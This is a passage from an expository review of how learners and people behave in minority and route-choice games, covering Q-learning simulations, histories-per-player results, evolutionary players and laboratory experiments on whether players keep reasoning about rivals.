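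*Artificial intelligence meets minority game* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) simulated 5,001 such agents, each with a learning rate and discount factor of 0.9 and a 2% chance of choosing at random. Each agent's situation was the side it had chosen last, so its table had four numbers. The population divided into agents who stayed on one side and agents who switched every round. While the two sides took turns winning, those who stayed won half the time and the switchers won every time.

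Despite their success, the switchers became fewer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a random choice turns a switcher into a stayer about once in 100 rounds, but turns a stayer into a switcher only about once in 800. With fewer switchers, the swings between the two sides shrank and the split came close to even. Without random exploration, both groups kept their size and the swings never shrank.

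These agents did not settle for good either. Once the swings were small, the same side sometimes won twice in a row, and many agents who had stayed on the losing side started to switch. This set off a burst of large swings, after which the split slowly evened out again. Even between bursts, switchers had no fixed role, because the fixed rule they followed had them changing sides.

Agents came much closer to complete sorting in a later study, *Optimal coordination of resources* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025). It used 101 agents who could see how many had gone to the bar in the previous round. The bar was crowded if more than half the agents went. The learning rate was 0.1 and the discount factor was 0.9. Exploration depended on a setting called temperature. Near zero, an agent almost always takes the action it values more, and at high temperatures it chooses almost at random.

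At very low temperatures, a single early win was enough to fix an agent's choice for a given attendance figure, and the population often got stuck repeating the same few figures, in one case every six rounds. Such a cycle lasts only if every agent wins at least once in it, because an agent that never wins gradually loses its preference and begins to choose differently. About 30% of runs still reached the best possible split, but volatility averaged about 1, the same as if agents chose by coin flip.

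Between temperatures of about 0.012 and 0.24, every run reached the best possible split, with fifty agents going to the bar, fifty staying home, and one switching at random. Volatility fell to about 0.01, the lowest value possible for 101 agents. The switching agent always put its own side in the majority, so it lost every round, while each of the others won half the time. The arrangement survived if one of the others occasionally made a random choice.

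Zheng and colleagues regard this as confirmation of the sorting that Whitehead predicted. Their result is slightly weaker than that, because each agent has separate values for every attendance figure. Attendance keeps moving between 50 and 51, and an agent with a fixed rule of going after 50 and staying home after 51 would fit the description, even though its action would keep changing.

Above a temperature of 0.24 the arrangement breaks down, and over part of the range the agents do worse than coin flips. Some agents still hold strong preferences for long stretches, and at any given time more of them may favour one side than the other. The rest change their preferences quickly and choose almost at random, so they do not offset the imbalance. The preferences all disappear only at temperatures of about 5 and above, where volatility returns to 1. Agents at a temperature of 0.1 also do worse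 than coin flips if they have a high learning rate and a low discount factor, meaning they forget quickly and give little weight to the future.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that earlier Q-learners kept fluctuating because they could see only their own past actions. That may be right, but the agents in the 2018 study also had a learning rate nine times as high and explored differently, so comparing the two studies cannot show which difference mattered most.

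### Freezing on old information

Agents can also stop moving before they reach an equilibrium. Vemula and Biswas (2025), in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*, simulated many overlapping minority games with 101 locations, where each agent could move only between its own two locations. The agents followed switching rules the researchers had written, so they did not learn as a Q-learner does.

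The rule that spread the agents most evenly in large populations has each agent compare the crowd at its present location with the crowd it remembers from its last stay at the other one. If the present crowd is larger, the agent moves with a probability equal to the difference divided by twice the present crowd. For example, an agent that is among 60 others and remembers 50 at the other location would move about 8% of the time.

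Eventually, all the agents stopped moving, although some were still at the more crowded of their two locations. Suppose an agent is in a crowd of 60 and remembers 80 at the other location, which now holds only 50. Under the rule, it stays, and because only a visit would update its memory, it never learns that the other location is now less crowded. Many of these memories date from early rounds, when the agents were spread very unevenly.

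Old information was useful for a while, because agents with different memories did not all move to the same empty location. When Vemula and Biswas let agents compare current crowds instead, the agents kept moving and spread out less evenly. But the final state is no evidence for the potential argument, because some agents stayed put only because they did not know they could reach a less crowded location by moving alone. In a pure equilibrium, agents who knew the current numbers would still have no reason to move.

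### Equilibria that give the losers no reason to stay

Another objection to the settling view applies specifically to the minority game. In a pure equilibrium, players on the majority side lose nothing by switching sides, so they have no reason to keep their roles. If two of them switch at once, a split of three to two becomes one to four. The potential argument shows that players eventually run out of moves that improve their own payoff, but it does not rule out moves that leave it unchanged.

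This problem does not affect every crowded game. At El Farol, with exactly 60 people in the bar, anyone who changed their choice would be worse off. Duffy and Hopkins chose a capacity of 2.1 instead of 2 for the same reason, and acknowledge that their theoretical results are considerably weaker when the capacity is a whole number. On the two roads, the problem arises only when the number of drivers is odd. With 50 drivers split evenly, a driver who moves loses 1.6 minutes. With 51, a driver on the busier road loses nothing by moving, because the other road then becomes the busier one.

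Marsili and colleagues also avoid the problem, because their players choose between tables. Switching tables changes a player's action for about half of all signals, so it is very likely to change the average payoff. In the equilibria they describe, every player would lose by switching.

For the plain minority game, the Q-learning result suggests another answer. Kets describes equilibria in which all players but one divide evenly between the two sides and the remaining player randomises with any probability. The 101 agents of Zheng and colleagues reached such an arrangement. Each of the 100 agents with a settled choice wins half the time and would never win if it alone switched, so each has a good reason to stay. That reason depends on the one agent that never settles. If that agent went to the bar every time, the other 50 there would lose every round and any of them could leave without doing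 any worse.

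## The view that the mix of agents decides

In the minority game, whether a player settles can depend on the group it plays in. When players each have a memory of five rounds and two random tables, many eventually settle on one table in a group of 51, but none do in a group of 301. The learning method and payoffs are the same in both groups. On the third view, then, predicting whether a learner will keep adapting requires knowing who else is playing.

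### Histories per player

The two groups differ in α = 2^*m*/*N*, the number of possible histories divided by the number of players. A memory (*m*) of five rounds gives 32 histories, so α is 0.63 in the smaller group and 0.11 in the larger one. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated the standard game with 11 to 1,001 players holding two tables each, and found that memory and group size affect volatility almost entirely through this ratio.

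When α is small, volatility is far above 1, the value for coin flips. As α rises, volatility drops below 1 and reaches its minimum, which for two tables per player lies near α = 0.34 in very large populations. After that it climbs slowly back towards 1. A group of 101 players can be in any of these conditions, depending on how far back the players look:

| Memory (*m*) | Possible histories | α | Volatility |
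|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | about 4 to 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | below 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.1 | about 0.95 |

The values for memories of 2 and 10 come from formulas that Hart and Johnson derived for these two extremes in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*. A volatility of 8 means a typical round splits the players about 65 to 36, compared with about 55 to 46 if they chose by coin flip. For 101 players, Savit and colleagues found the lowest volatility at a memory of 6, where α is 0.63, so the figure of 0.34 is only a rough guide for groups of this size.

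Volatility is high at small α because players tend to crowd onto whichever side won the last time the same history came up. Savit and colleagues calculate that if blue wins the first time, then in a large group only the quarter of players whose tables both list red will choose red the next time. The other three-quarters choose blue and lose. The tables listing red then gain a point, which levels the scores and makes the third occasion close to random. On the fourth, players crowd onto the side that won the third. The crowding is usually less extreme than this, because points from other histories also affect which table a player prefers.

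### Opposite rules cancel out

Two players whose tables differ in every row always choose different sides, so together they add nothing to the imbalance. Hart and Johnson use this to explain volatility at every value of α. With a memory of 2 there are 16 possible tables, but dealing players their tables from a certain eight gives almost the same volatility as dealing from all 16. These eight form four pairs of exact opposites, and any two tables from different pairs agree on exactly half the histories. For a memory of *m*, 2^(*m*+1) tables are enough, which is why the important ratio involves 2^*m* and not the far larger number of possible tables.

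Tables from different pairs are unrelated on average, so each pair makes its own contribution to the variance. That contribution is the square of the surplus of players on one table over players on its opposite. For 101 players with a memory of 2, ranking the eight tables by score gives these averages:

| Pair of opposite tables, by rank | Players on the better one | Players on the worse one | Surplus | Surplus squared |
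|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 8th | 23.7 | 1.6 | 22.1 | 488 |
| 2nd and 7th | 20.5 | 4.7 | 15.8 | 249 |
| 3rd and 6th | 17.4 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 90 |
| 4th and 5th | 14.2 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 10 |

Everyone who holds the best table uses it, while only players who drew the worst table twice use it. The squares sum to 837, and dividing by 101 players gives a volatility of 8.3. This assumes that the most popular table is always the opposite of the least popular. If the opposite of a popular table could be anywhere in the ranking, the estimate falls by half, to 4.1.

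At a memory of 5, the representative set grows to 64 tables. The players together hold 202 tables, or about three copies of each, and some players have two poor tables and must use one of them. In Hart and Johnson's simulations, the opposite of the most popular table was now very popular too, so the two large groups using these tables nearly cancelled each other out. At a memory of 10, the set has 2,048 tables, and the chance that anyone is using the exact opposite of a given player's table is only about 5%. With so few opposites, the players act almost independently, and volatility is about 0.95.

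A table's success therefore depends on which tables the other players use. When a table does well among 101 players, it is because enough of the others use tables that disagree with it, and it would fail if they all copied it. Kets adds that being predictable benefits a player only if others are predictable too.

### Predictability and the frozen share

Physicists use the predictability, *H*, to measure whether past results help anyone choose a side, which volatility does not show. For each history, they average the difference between the two sides over all the rounds that followed it. They then square these averages and take their mean. If blue is ahead by an average of 6, −2, 0 and 4 players after the four histories of a two-round memory, *H* is (36 + 4 + 0 + 16)/4 = 14. If a history leads to a rush onto blue as often as to an equal rush onto red, its average is zero, however big the rushes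 are.

In very crowded games *H* is therefore zero even though volatility is high. Savit and colleagues found that in games with 101 players and a memory of 4, each side won half the time after every sequence of four winners, and no player won significantly more than half of the rounds. Sequences of five winners helped predict the next winner, but these players could not look back that far. With a memory of 6 or more, the sequences players could see were informative, and some players won more than half the time.

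*H* also determines the frozen share, the fraction of players who eventually stop changing tables. Challet and Marsili point out in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* that a player freezes only if one table keeps gaining points on the other. The share is therefore zero when α is below 0.34, where *H* is zero. It jumps just above that value, and Moro reports that most players near the threshold stay with one table forever. *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game* gives the equivalent condition that players can freeze only if the same side tends to win when a history recurs.

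Players can freeze because other players who cannot respond make the game predictable. Two random tables agree on about half their rows, so for any history about 50 of the 101 players will choose the same side whichever table they use. These players rarely divide evenly. One side typically has a surplus of about seven, which the remaining players reduce by exploiting it. They can remove the surplus after every history if there are few histories per player, but if there are many, part of it remains because each player's choice between two tables has to serve for all the histories at once.

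Challet and Marsili removed committed players by giving everyone two exactly opposite tables, and volatility then never fell below 1. Giving players more tables has a similar but milder effect, because a player's tables all agree on only a quarter of histories with three tables and an eighth with four. Each player would gain from an extra table, but if everyone gets one, they all do worse, at least above the threshold. In this model, a group coordinates well partly because many of its members cannot adapt to the current history.

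The frozen share falls again at high α because each player's own effect on the outcome puts the table they are using at a disadvantage. To freeze, a player needs a table that stays ahead despite this handicap. With very many histories, two random tables collect similar mixtures of good and bad rows, so neither is likely to be that much better. Challet and Marsili's approximation for this case implies that about 5% of players freeze at α = 4 and about 0.2% at α = 10. In their simulations the share fell somewhat more slowly, by about 30% for each increase of 1 in α. Players who do freeze earn more on average than those who do not.

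A frozen player's actions can still vary. If the player in the earlier five-player example freezes on Rule 1 and all four histories are equally common, the player still chooses each side half the time. With a memory of 5, tables that list the same side in every row are so rare that hardly any frozen player has a fixed role. A high share of frozen players is therefore evidence that players settle on fixed rules, but it does not show that they sort into fixed roles.

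### What false histories show

The account based on opposite tables also explains why Cavagna could replace the true history with a random one without changing the volatility. Hart and Johnson's calculation does not depend on which history appears, as long as every history appears often. But the choices of two players with opposite tables cancel out only if both players look up the same row, which is why coordination disappeared when each player received a different false history.

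The later corrections to Cavagna's result are also relevant to freezing. Above the threshold, real play produces some histories more often than others. According to Challet and Marsili's later paper on memory, this reduces the effective number of histories and therefore the effective α, so *H* is lower and more players freeze than they would with false histories.

In crowded games, the true history makes coordination worse. *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* reports simulations with up to 3,232 players, in which volatility was higher with true histories whenever α was below about 0.2. The gap widened as the number of players grew. Variation between runs had hidden it in Cavagna's work with 101 players. With true histories, each history tends to come up twice in every 2^(*m*+1) rounds, and a different side wins each time. This brings the scores of all the tables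 back to the same level, and players go back to swapping tables. False histories have no such cycle, so the scores drift further apart. Players then stay longer with one table, which helps the group slightly. Hung and Liaw, in *Effective memory of the minority game*, also found substantial differences between true and random histories in crowded games.

These corrections affect how large the swings are and how many players freeze, but with either kind of history the game is still crowded at low α and close to random at high α.

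### Players who can change their rules

So far, players have had to keep the tables they drew at the start. Savit and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that if players could discover new rules, some kinds of evolution would eliminate the crowded condition and bring the population close to its best-coordinated point.

In *Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population*, Johnson, Hui and colleagues (1999) simulated 101 players who can change their strategies. The players share a record of which side won the last time each three-round history came up. Each player has a number *p*, the probability of choosing the side in the record, so a player with *p* = 1 always follows the record and one with *p* = 0 always opposes it. Players gain a point for each win and lose one for each loss. When a player's score falls below −4, the player draws a new *p* close to the old one and restarts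 with a score of zero.

Most players ended up with *p* near 0 or 1, whatever values they started with. Players with *p* near one half did badly and became rare. Compared with a game in which everyone chose by coin flip, the number of players on each side varied less, and players kept the same *p* for about twice as long.

A game with three players shows why the extremes do well. If all three toss coins, each loses an average of half a point per round. If instead one always follows the record, one always opposes it and the third tosses a coin, the first two are always on different sides. The third therefore joins one of them in the majority and loses every round, while the other two each win half the time and break even. The average loss per player is a third of a point, the lowest possible, since only one of the three can win. The 101 Q-learners that split into two groups of fifty and one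 permanent loser had reached a similar arrangement.

Johnson and colleagues' individual players, however, kept changing *p* after bad runs, while the overall distribution stayed almost the same. Even a player who kept *p* = 1 would switch sides whenever the record indicated the other side. The split is therefore between two opposing rules, and the membership of each group keeps changing. *Segregation in a competing and evolving population* makes the related point that attendance in the bar game stays close to capacity only if the population is mixed.

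The split also depends on the payoffs. *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game* reports that when the penalty for losing sufficiently exceeds the reward for winning, players gather around *p* = ½ instead, and the distribution never becomes steady. Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo replied in *Comment on "Self-Segregation versus Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game"* that this clustering is much weaker than the split and disappears as the reward for winning shrinks towards zero. Even so, the extremes did not dominate under harsh payoffs, so the mix of players cannot be the only factor.

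Some evidence suggests that selection improves coordination among strategies written by people. When Linde simulated all the strategies that participants had submitted, the results were close to those of players who choose by coin flip. The evolutionary competition mentioned earlier, which favoured strategies that rarely change sides, reduced the 107 distinct strategies to four after 500 generations, and those four coordinated much better than the full set had.

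### Are random, permanent rules realistic?

The main objection to this view is that its clearest results come from players with a few random tables that they can never replace. Kets defends the random draw. In a game where any rule can work if enough others use the opposite one, researchers have no good basis for deciding in advance which rules are sensible, and if they choose a few, they risk determining the result. Random tables avoid that choice, and opposing groups still form. Players might also reasonably hold different rules because their experiences differ, and consider only a few because their capacity is limited.

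This is a good defence of the claim that opposing rules emerge, but it supports the numbers less well. The threshold of 0.34 applies to players with two random tables. By the approximate formula that Kets reports, it rises to 0.84 with three tables and 1.34 with four, and when a player's two tables are opposites, coordination disappears. Because the threshold depends on the players' tables, we should not expect a group of real drivers to change its behaviour at 34 histories per 100 people.

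The tables also leave out some simple rules. They record which side won but not what the player did, so they cannot express "switch every round", which some of the Q-learners did. They also cannot include randomisation. Linde found that many participants' strategies fell outside the sets that researchers had simulated, because they used explicit randomisation or responded to the exact outcome as well as to whether the participant had won. In an earlier road experiment that Kets describes, researchers could not classify the rules of 42% of participants. She suggests that some of them may have used rules with no intuitive interpretation, as the model allows, but they may equally have changed rules during the experiment.

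The claim of permanence is harder to defend than the claim of randomness. Players in a very crowded game would benefit from looking further back or trying a new rule, but they can do neither in the model. The finding that no player freezes there may therefore be weak evidence about learners who can do either. If Savit and colleagues are right that evolution would move such a population towards its best-coordinated point, the population would end up close to the point where the largest share of players freeze. That would support the view that learners settle, although they would settle on rules rather than roles.

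Another limitation is that α depends on the numbers of players and histories but not on the kinds of player. The standard simulations show that the number of competitors and the variety of their rules matter, but because they use only one type of learner, they do not show how a forecaster would fare among players who repeat themselves. Johnson and colleagues' model comes closer to addressing that question because its players respond differently to the same record, but none of them forecasts what the others will do.

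Machine learners don't necessarily fit the model's assumptions either. A Q-learner builds its own tables from its results instead of starting with a fixed set. The 101 Q-learners described earlier all ran the same program but still divided into opposing groups, so the variety that the minority game provides at the start can also develop during play. This is less certain for agents running the same language model, since they may start with rules that are much more similar than randomly drawn ones.

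## Do people stop reasoning about others as they gain experience?

Unlike a simulated player, a person can start a crowded game by trying to predict the other players and later switch to something easier. Laboratory experiments suggest that many people make this switch, but only partly. In several experiments, players repeated their choices more often with practice. In one that recorded players' discussions, they talked less about their rivals and more about their own record over time.

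### Steady totals, unsteady players

In the first market-entry experiment, which Kahneman published in 1988, the average number of entrants came very close to the market's capacity. The same happened in later experiments, including the one in Erev and Rapoport's *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998).

Individual players were much less orderly than these totals. *The Minority Game Unpacked* (Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner, 2011) reviews Erev and Rapoport's study with several related ones. Players varied their own choices, continued to use different rules from one another, and rarely followed a pure or mixed equilibrium strategy. Simple rules that based each choice on the payoff from the previous round or rounds described their play quite accurately, without assuming that players predicted what others would do.

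Kets reports that Erev and Rapoport also found that telling players what the others had done could lower average payoffs. This could happen even if players used the information. If several people notice that few entered last time, they may all decide to enter and end up worse off.

Zwick and Rapoport found in a 2002 experiment that even the totals did not converge to equilibrium when payoffs were nonlinear and departures from equilibrium cost more.

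In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues gave players unusually long to learn. In each of 12 sessions, 18 students chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 + 2*n* units of time and the side road took 12 + 3*n*, where *n* is the number of drivers on that road. With 12 drivers on the main road and 6 on the side road, both take 30, and a driver who switched alone would need 32 or 33. Drivers always learned how long their own journey had taken, and in half the sessions they also learned the time on the other road.

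The side road carried an average of 5.98 drivers in the first kind of session and 6.06 in the second, almost exactly the equilibrium number. But the number kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94 in every session, and four or five of the 18 drivers changed roads in a typical round. The drivers were not in the symmetric mixed equilibrium either, where each driver takes the main road with a probability of 68%. That equilibrium would have produced 72% more road changes than Selten and colleagues observed.

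Some drivers switched roads less as they gained experience. In all six sessions where drivers saw the travel times on both roads, the number of road changes fell over the 200 rounds. In the six sessions where drivers saw only their own times, it fell in two, rose in two and showed no clear trend in two. Those drivers had to visit the other road to find out how fast it was, so they had a reason to keep switching besides outguessing others. Only four of the 216 drivers stayed on one road throughout. In every session, drivers who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

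### Direct and contrary responders

Selten and colleagues looked for the rule each driver used to decide whether to change roads. A direct responder leaves a road after a bad journey and stays after a good one. A contrary responder does the opposite, expecting a good journey to attract other drivers and a bad one to deter them.

They measured each driver's tendency with the Yule coefficient,

*Q* = (*c*₋*s*₊ − *c*₊*s*₋) / (*c*₋*s*₊ + *c*₊*s*₋)

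Here *c* is the number of rounds after which the driver changed roads, and *s* is the number after which the driver stayed. The minus sign marks rounds that paid less than the equilibrium payoff, and the plus sign marks rounds that paid more. Suppose a driver changes roads after 40 of 80 bad journeys but only 10 of 80 good ones. Then *Q* is (40 × 70 − 10 × 40) / (40 × 70 + 10 × 40) = 0.75, which indicates a direct responder. A purely contrary driver would score −1, and a driver who ignored the quality of the journey would score about 0.

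With cut-offs at 0.5 and −0.5, 44% of the drivers were direct responders, 14% were contrary responders and 42% were neither. More drivers scored near the extremes than in the middle, which would be unlikely if journey quality had no effect on their choices.

*Contrarians do better*, a paper on another route-choice experiment, calls the direct response "naïve" and the contrary response "strategic". Direct responders were again more common, and contrary responders had shorter journeys on average. Route switching fell considerably from one phase to the next, but showed no significant trend within a phase.

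These labels are too strong, because a direct response can also rest on a forecast. Selten and colleagues point out that such a response makes sense for a driver who expects today's crowded road to be crowded again tomorrow. Only about a quarter of the drivers in their sessions changed roads in a typical round, so it was reasonable to expect most others to stay.

Drivers can respond contrarily without forecasting what others will do. Selten and colleagues simulated 18 reinforcement learners much like the simplest ones in Duffy and Hopkins's study. Each round, they chose whether to take the main road, take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily. All 18 started identical, but many came to rely mainly on one option because their early results differed. Both kinds of responder emerged, as they had among the students, even though the simulated drivers did not model other drivers.

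The match with the students' behaviour is limited evidence. Selten and colleagues tried 12,100 combinations of starting values, and only one brought all six of their summary measures within the range seen in the experiments. They also built the contrary response into the simulation as a ready-made option. The simulation therefore shows that people could behave this way without forecasting, but not that they did.

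### Repetition in the minority game

People also repeat themselves in the minority game. Bottazzi and Devetag observed groups of five for 100 rounds, and their fuller account, *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (2007), reports that players' choices depended more on their own past choices than on which side had won. The groups usually did significantly better than they would have by flipping coins. Showing players several past rounds instead of just the last seemed to help the group, while showing them one another's individual choices did not.

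Information about individuals did affect how people played. In an earlier working paper, *Coordination and self-organization in minority games*, Bottazzi and Devetag (2002) found that a substantial share of players repeated their last choice more often than a randomising player would. This tendency was stronger when players could see what each of the others had chosen. According to Devetag and colleagues, players in these experiments also drifted towards always choosing the same side as the game went on, and more so with full information. Chmura and Pitz obtained a similar result in a 2006 minority-game experiment with two levels of information, where, according to *The Minority of Three-Game*, participants who could see more repeated their previous choice more often.

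One explanation for why people react less when they can see more is that they have too much to process. Selten and colleagues suggest that drivers with too much information may fall back on simple heuristics. Another explanation is that repeating a choice is itself strategic. A player whom the others can identify may gain by staying on red, because the others can then expect at least one player there and may avoid it. Without individual information, players can't tell who is committed to which side. The strategic explanation would also fit the market-entry game of Duffy and Hopkins, in which only groups that saw individual choices settled into stable roles. Both explanations predict the same choices, although the first implies that players have stopped reasoning about others and the second implies that they are reasoning about them quite carefully.

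### Letting players set the odds

We cannot tell whether a player who chooses red, blue, blue and red is randomising or has a reason for each choice. In *The Minority of Three-Game*, players therefore set the odds of each side instead of choosing one. In each of 50 rounds, all 108 students filled their own virtual urns with 100 balls, marked X or Y in any proportion, and the computer drew one ball from each urn to decide that student's side. The computer put the students into new groups of three after every round.

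On average, the urns held 49 X balls and players won 25.4% of the time, close to the 50 balls and 25% expected if everyone had flipped a fair coin. But individual players behaved very differently. One student put in 50 balls of each kind every round, another regularly alternated between 100 X balls and none, and a third varied the mixture but avoided both extremes.

In *The Minority of Three-Game*, players left their urn unchanged in more than half of all cases, and only 5% of these unchanged urns held a single kind of ball. So these players were often repeating a mixture rather than a single action. Someone who always keeps a 50–50 urn follows a fixed rule, even though an observer who saw only the chosen sides would notice frequent switching.

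The study also tested which of eight methods came closest to each student's urns. Reinforcement learning fitted 29% of the students best, while coin-flipping and a form of experience-weighted attraction each fitted 24% best. For 16%, the closest was a method that adds credit to whichever side would have been the better choice. Fictitious play, which does forecast, did badly, as did a version that replies only to the last round. Students could look up the last five rounds, but they mostly looked at their own and their opponents' payoffs in the last one.

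This counts against forecasting, though less heavily than the ranking suggests. The four best methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, and experience-weighted attraction combines elements of reinforcement and learning about others. The scoring also put fictitious play at a disadvantage. Whenever that method favours a side, it predicts 100 balls of one kind, so it misses a 50–50 urn by 50 balls however sensible the player's beliefs are. The students also had little to forecast, because their opponents changed every round and they could not learn a particular rival's habits, whereas commuters and competing firms often face the same rivals for years.

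### How many rules fit the same choices

Even a complete record of a player's choices cannot show which rule the player follows. Andersen and de Peretti (2020), in *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces*, note that different strategies can produce the same history of play even with only two players. Linde considers it impossible to infer people's strategies from the existing laboratory experiments, because there are so many possible strategies and so few rounds.

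Suppose a player follows one table that lists a side for every possible sequence of the last seven winning sides. The table has 128 rows, but only 93 choices in a 100-round session follow a complete seven-round history. At least 35 rows therefore never come up, and each could list either side. This means more than 34 billion tables fit the player's choices perfectly, even if we assume the player never randomises or changes rules.

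Longer sessions would narrow this down, but none of these experiments ran for more than 200 rounds, which is less than a year of commuting. The groups were also small, with between three and 18 people choosing at a time. In a group of three, one player's switch often decides who wins, and it is feasible to keep track of both rivals. Neither is true of a city's traffic. (Ezaki and colleagues' two-road experiments of 2026 provide more recent evidence on people, in games they also gave to language models.)

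### Teams that discussed their choices aloud

In a 2014 study, Devetag and colleagues observed people's reasons as well as their choices by having teams play the minority game instead of individuals, so that teammates had to talk to one another. There were 12 groups, each made up of three teams of three people. Each team had its own room with a computer and a video camera. The same three teams played together for 100 rounds. Before each round, teammates discussed what to do for as long as they liked and voted if they could not agree. In six groups, the teams learned only which side had won. In the other six, they also saw what each team had chosen.

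A round has one winning team unless all three teams choose the same side, so teams choosing by coin flip would produce a winner 75% of the time. The groups averaged 73% in the first 25 rounds and 92% in the last 25. Eleven of the twelve groups improved between these periods, and the other stayed level.

As the groups improved, some teams settled on a side. No team chose the same side more than 90% of the time in the first 25 rounds, but 11 of the 36 did in the last 25. Unlike in the earlier experiments, teams that saw individual choices were not significantly more likely to settle on one side.

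Four groups ended up with one team nearly always on side A, another nearly always on side B, and a third that used both. In one of these groups, the first two teams stayed on their sides for the last 25 rounds, while the third chose A 15 times and B 10 times. The third team lost every round, like the one unsettled agent among Zheng and colleagues' 101 Q-learners. The team on B won 15 rounds and the team on A won 10.

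It is hard to tell from the choices in these 25 rounds how the teams were reasoning. The team on A may have stayed there out of habit, but a team that had correctly forecast both rivals would also have stayed, since it would never have won on B. The losing team could have been tossing a coin, trying and failing to predict its rivals, or switching out of boredom, a motive that Devetag and colleagues gave its own category when they sorted the discussions.

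Teams that settled on one side did not always stay there. In rounds 51 to 75 of another group, one team always chose A, one always chose B, and the third used both and lost every time. In the last 25 rounds, the third team always chose A, and the team that had previously stayed on A used both sides. The third team probably settled on A first, which meant that the team already there could no longer win by staying. If so, at least one of the settled teams responded to a change in a rival's behaviour, although the 25-round averages do not show who moved first.

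### What the teams talked about

Two people who did not know the study's purpose sorted every sentence of the transcripts, once by the kind of reason it gave and once by the action it proposed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 for reasons and 0.68 for actions, about the level researchers usually require. Devetag and colleagues used only the sentences on which both agreed.

Two-thirds of the statements proposed a choice without giving a reason. Among the rest, 53.5% of the reasons in the main categories concerned the other teams and 32.5% concerned the team's own past choices and results. About 9% concerned patterns in the winning side, and 4% were attempts to understand the game in general. Teams that saw only the winning side devoted 40% of their reasons to other teams and 47% to their own record, compared with 67% and 18% for teams that saw every choice.

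Hardly anyone proposed the equilibrium strategies that economists describe. Only 0.6% of proposals were to randomise, which suggests that people depart from the symmetric mixed equilibrium because they are not trying to play it, and not only because they are bad at producing random sequences. Proposals that the teams take turns winning were rarer still, at about 0.1% even where every choice was visible. Nearly 90% of proposals covered only the next round.

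Devetag and colleagues conclude that people play this game with little sophistication, much like reinforcement learners, but their figures only partly support this. The most common specific kind of reason, at about 35% of the five main subcategories, was a statement about another team's next move or strategy. The teams were therefore often at least trying to play strategically. They seldom went one step further and considered what the other teams expected of them, and such statements made up 4% of the same subcategories.

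### From rivals to their own record

To see how the reasoning changed, Devetag and colleagues divided each team's statements into five equal parts and compared the first with the last.

| Information and subject of the reason | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Winning side only: other teams | 46% | 29% |
| Winning side only: own record | 33% | 55% |
| Every team's choice: other teams | 78% | 53% |
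| Every team's choice: own record | 13% | 29% |

All four changes were statistically significant. With either kind of information, teams became more interested in what had worked for them and less interested in their rivals. This is the most direct evidence that people reason less about others as they gain experience, but the teams did not stop doing so. At the end, about half of the reasons given by teams that could see every choice were still about other teams, and 100 rounds are too few to tell whether that share would have kept falling.

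Among teams that saw only the winning side, predictions about rivals also fell from 56% to 24% of the talk about other teams, probably because rivals are hard to predict when you can't tell their choices apart. Among teams that saw every choice, the share barely changed, from 49% to 46%, which Devetag and colleagues take to mean that attention to others' behaviour remained high. But these teams were talking less about other teams overall, so predictions must have dropped from roughly 38% of all their reasons to 24%.

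Success seems to have encouraged the shift, as in reinforcement learning. Teams that won more often in the middle of the game talked more about their past successes at the end, even after controlling for how much they had done so at the start.

There is also a more strategic explanation. Once two teams have taken fixed sides, their rivals' next moves are obvious and there is nothing left to discuss. A team that says "A is working, let's stay" may be relying on a forecast it made thirty rounds earlier. Only a change in a rival's behaviour would show whether the team was still paying attention. Devetag and colleagues did not introduce such changes, so their experiment cannot settle the question, apart from occasional exchanges of roles like the one described above.

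### Beliefs, earnings and the effect on rivals

Few statements were about what other teams expected, but teams that made more of them earned more. In a regression across the 36 teams, each extra percentage point in the share of such statements was associated with about 1.2 more points over the 100 rounds, in which the average team earned 28. None of the other four subcategories were significantly related to earnings.

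This result is interesting but fragile. It rests on a rare kind of statement, and the three teams in a group compete for the same points, so they are not independent observations. It also doesn't show whether this reasoning helps teams win, because a winning team may have more reason to wonder whether its rivals have noticed. If reasoning about beliefs does help, the teams gave up something useful, because it fell from 6% of the talk about other teams in the first fifth to 1% in the last, although this drop was only marginally significant.

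Teams that switched sides less often also earned more, with each additional switch associated with about 0.28 fewer points. Teams that more often argued for repeating their last choice did better even after accounting for how often they switched. Some of the best-performing teams thought about what rivals expected of them, and some kept to their side, though a team could do both.

If a team's two rivals talked a lot about other teams in the middle of the game, that team talked less about other teams at the end. The teams could not hear one another, so any influence must have passed through their choices. Perhaps rivals who keep reacting are too hard to predict, so a team facing them falls back on its own experience. Devetag and colleagues leave the explanation open.

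If the effect is real, people reason less about others when those around them reason more, which supports the view that the mix of players decides who stays strategic. However, the evidence is thin, as the effect is significant only at the 10% level, and its size is easy to overstate. Taken alone, the estimate implies that when rivals' share of talk about other teams rises by 10 percentage points, a team's own share falls by 16 points. But rivals who talk more about other teams usually talk less about themselves, and the same regression gives rivals' talk about themselves a negative effect too. If rivals shift 10 points from talk about themselves to talk about other teams, the estimated reduction is about 5 points.

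## Does reasoning about others pay in a crowd?

The teams that Devetag and colleagues recorded talked less about their rivals as the game went on, while their groups wasted fewer rounds. The teams may have stopped thinking and been lucky, or thinking about rivals may have stopped being worth the effort. To tell which, we need to know how much a player can gain from a good forecast in a crowded game.

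### Rules that are good enough

Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who introduced the term bounded rationality in the 1950s, argued that people set a standard, take the first option that meets it, and rarely search for the best one. He called this satisficing.

Whether satisficers settle depends on how much they demand. Suppose the 50 drivers in the two-road game consider switching only after a journey of 65 minutes or more. Switching stops once neither road carries more than 28 drivers, because the journey takes 64.8 minutes with 28 drivers on a road and 66.4 with 29. With 28 on one road and 22 on the other, the average journey is only about 35 seconds longer than with an even split. But if every driver insists on less than 60 minutes, somebody is always dissatisfied and the switching never ends.

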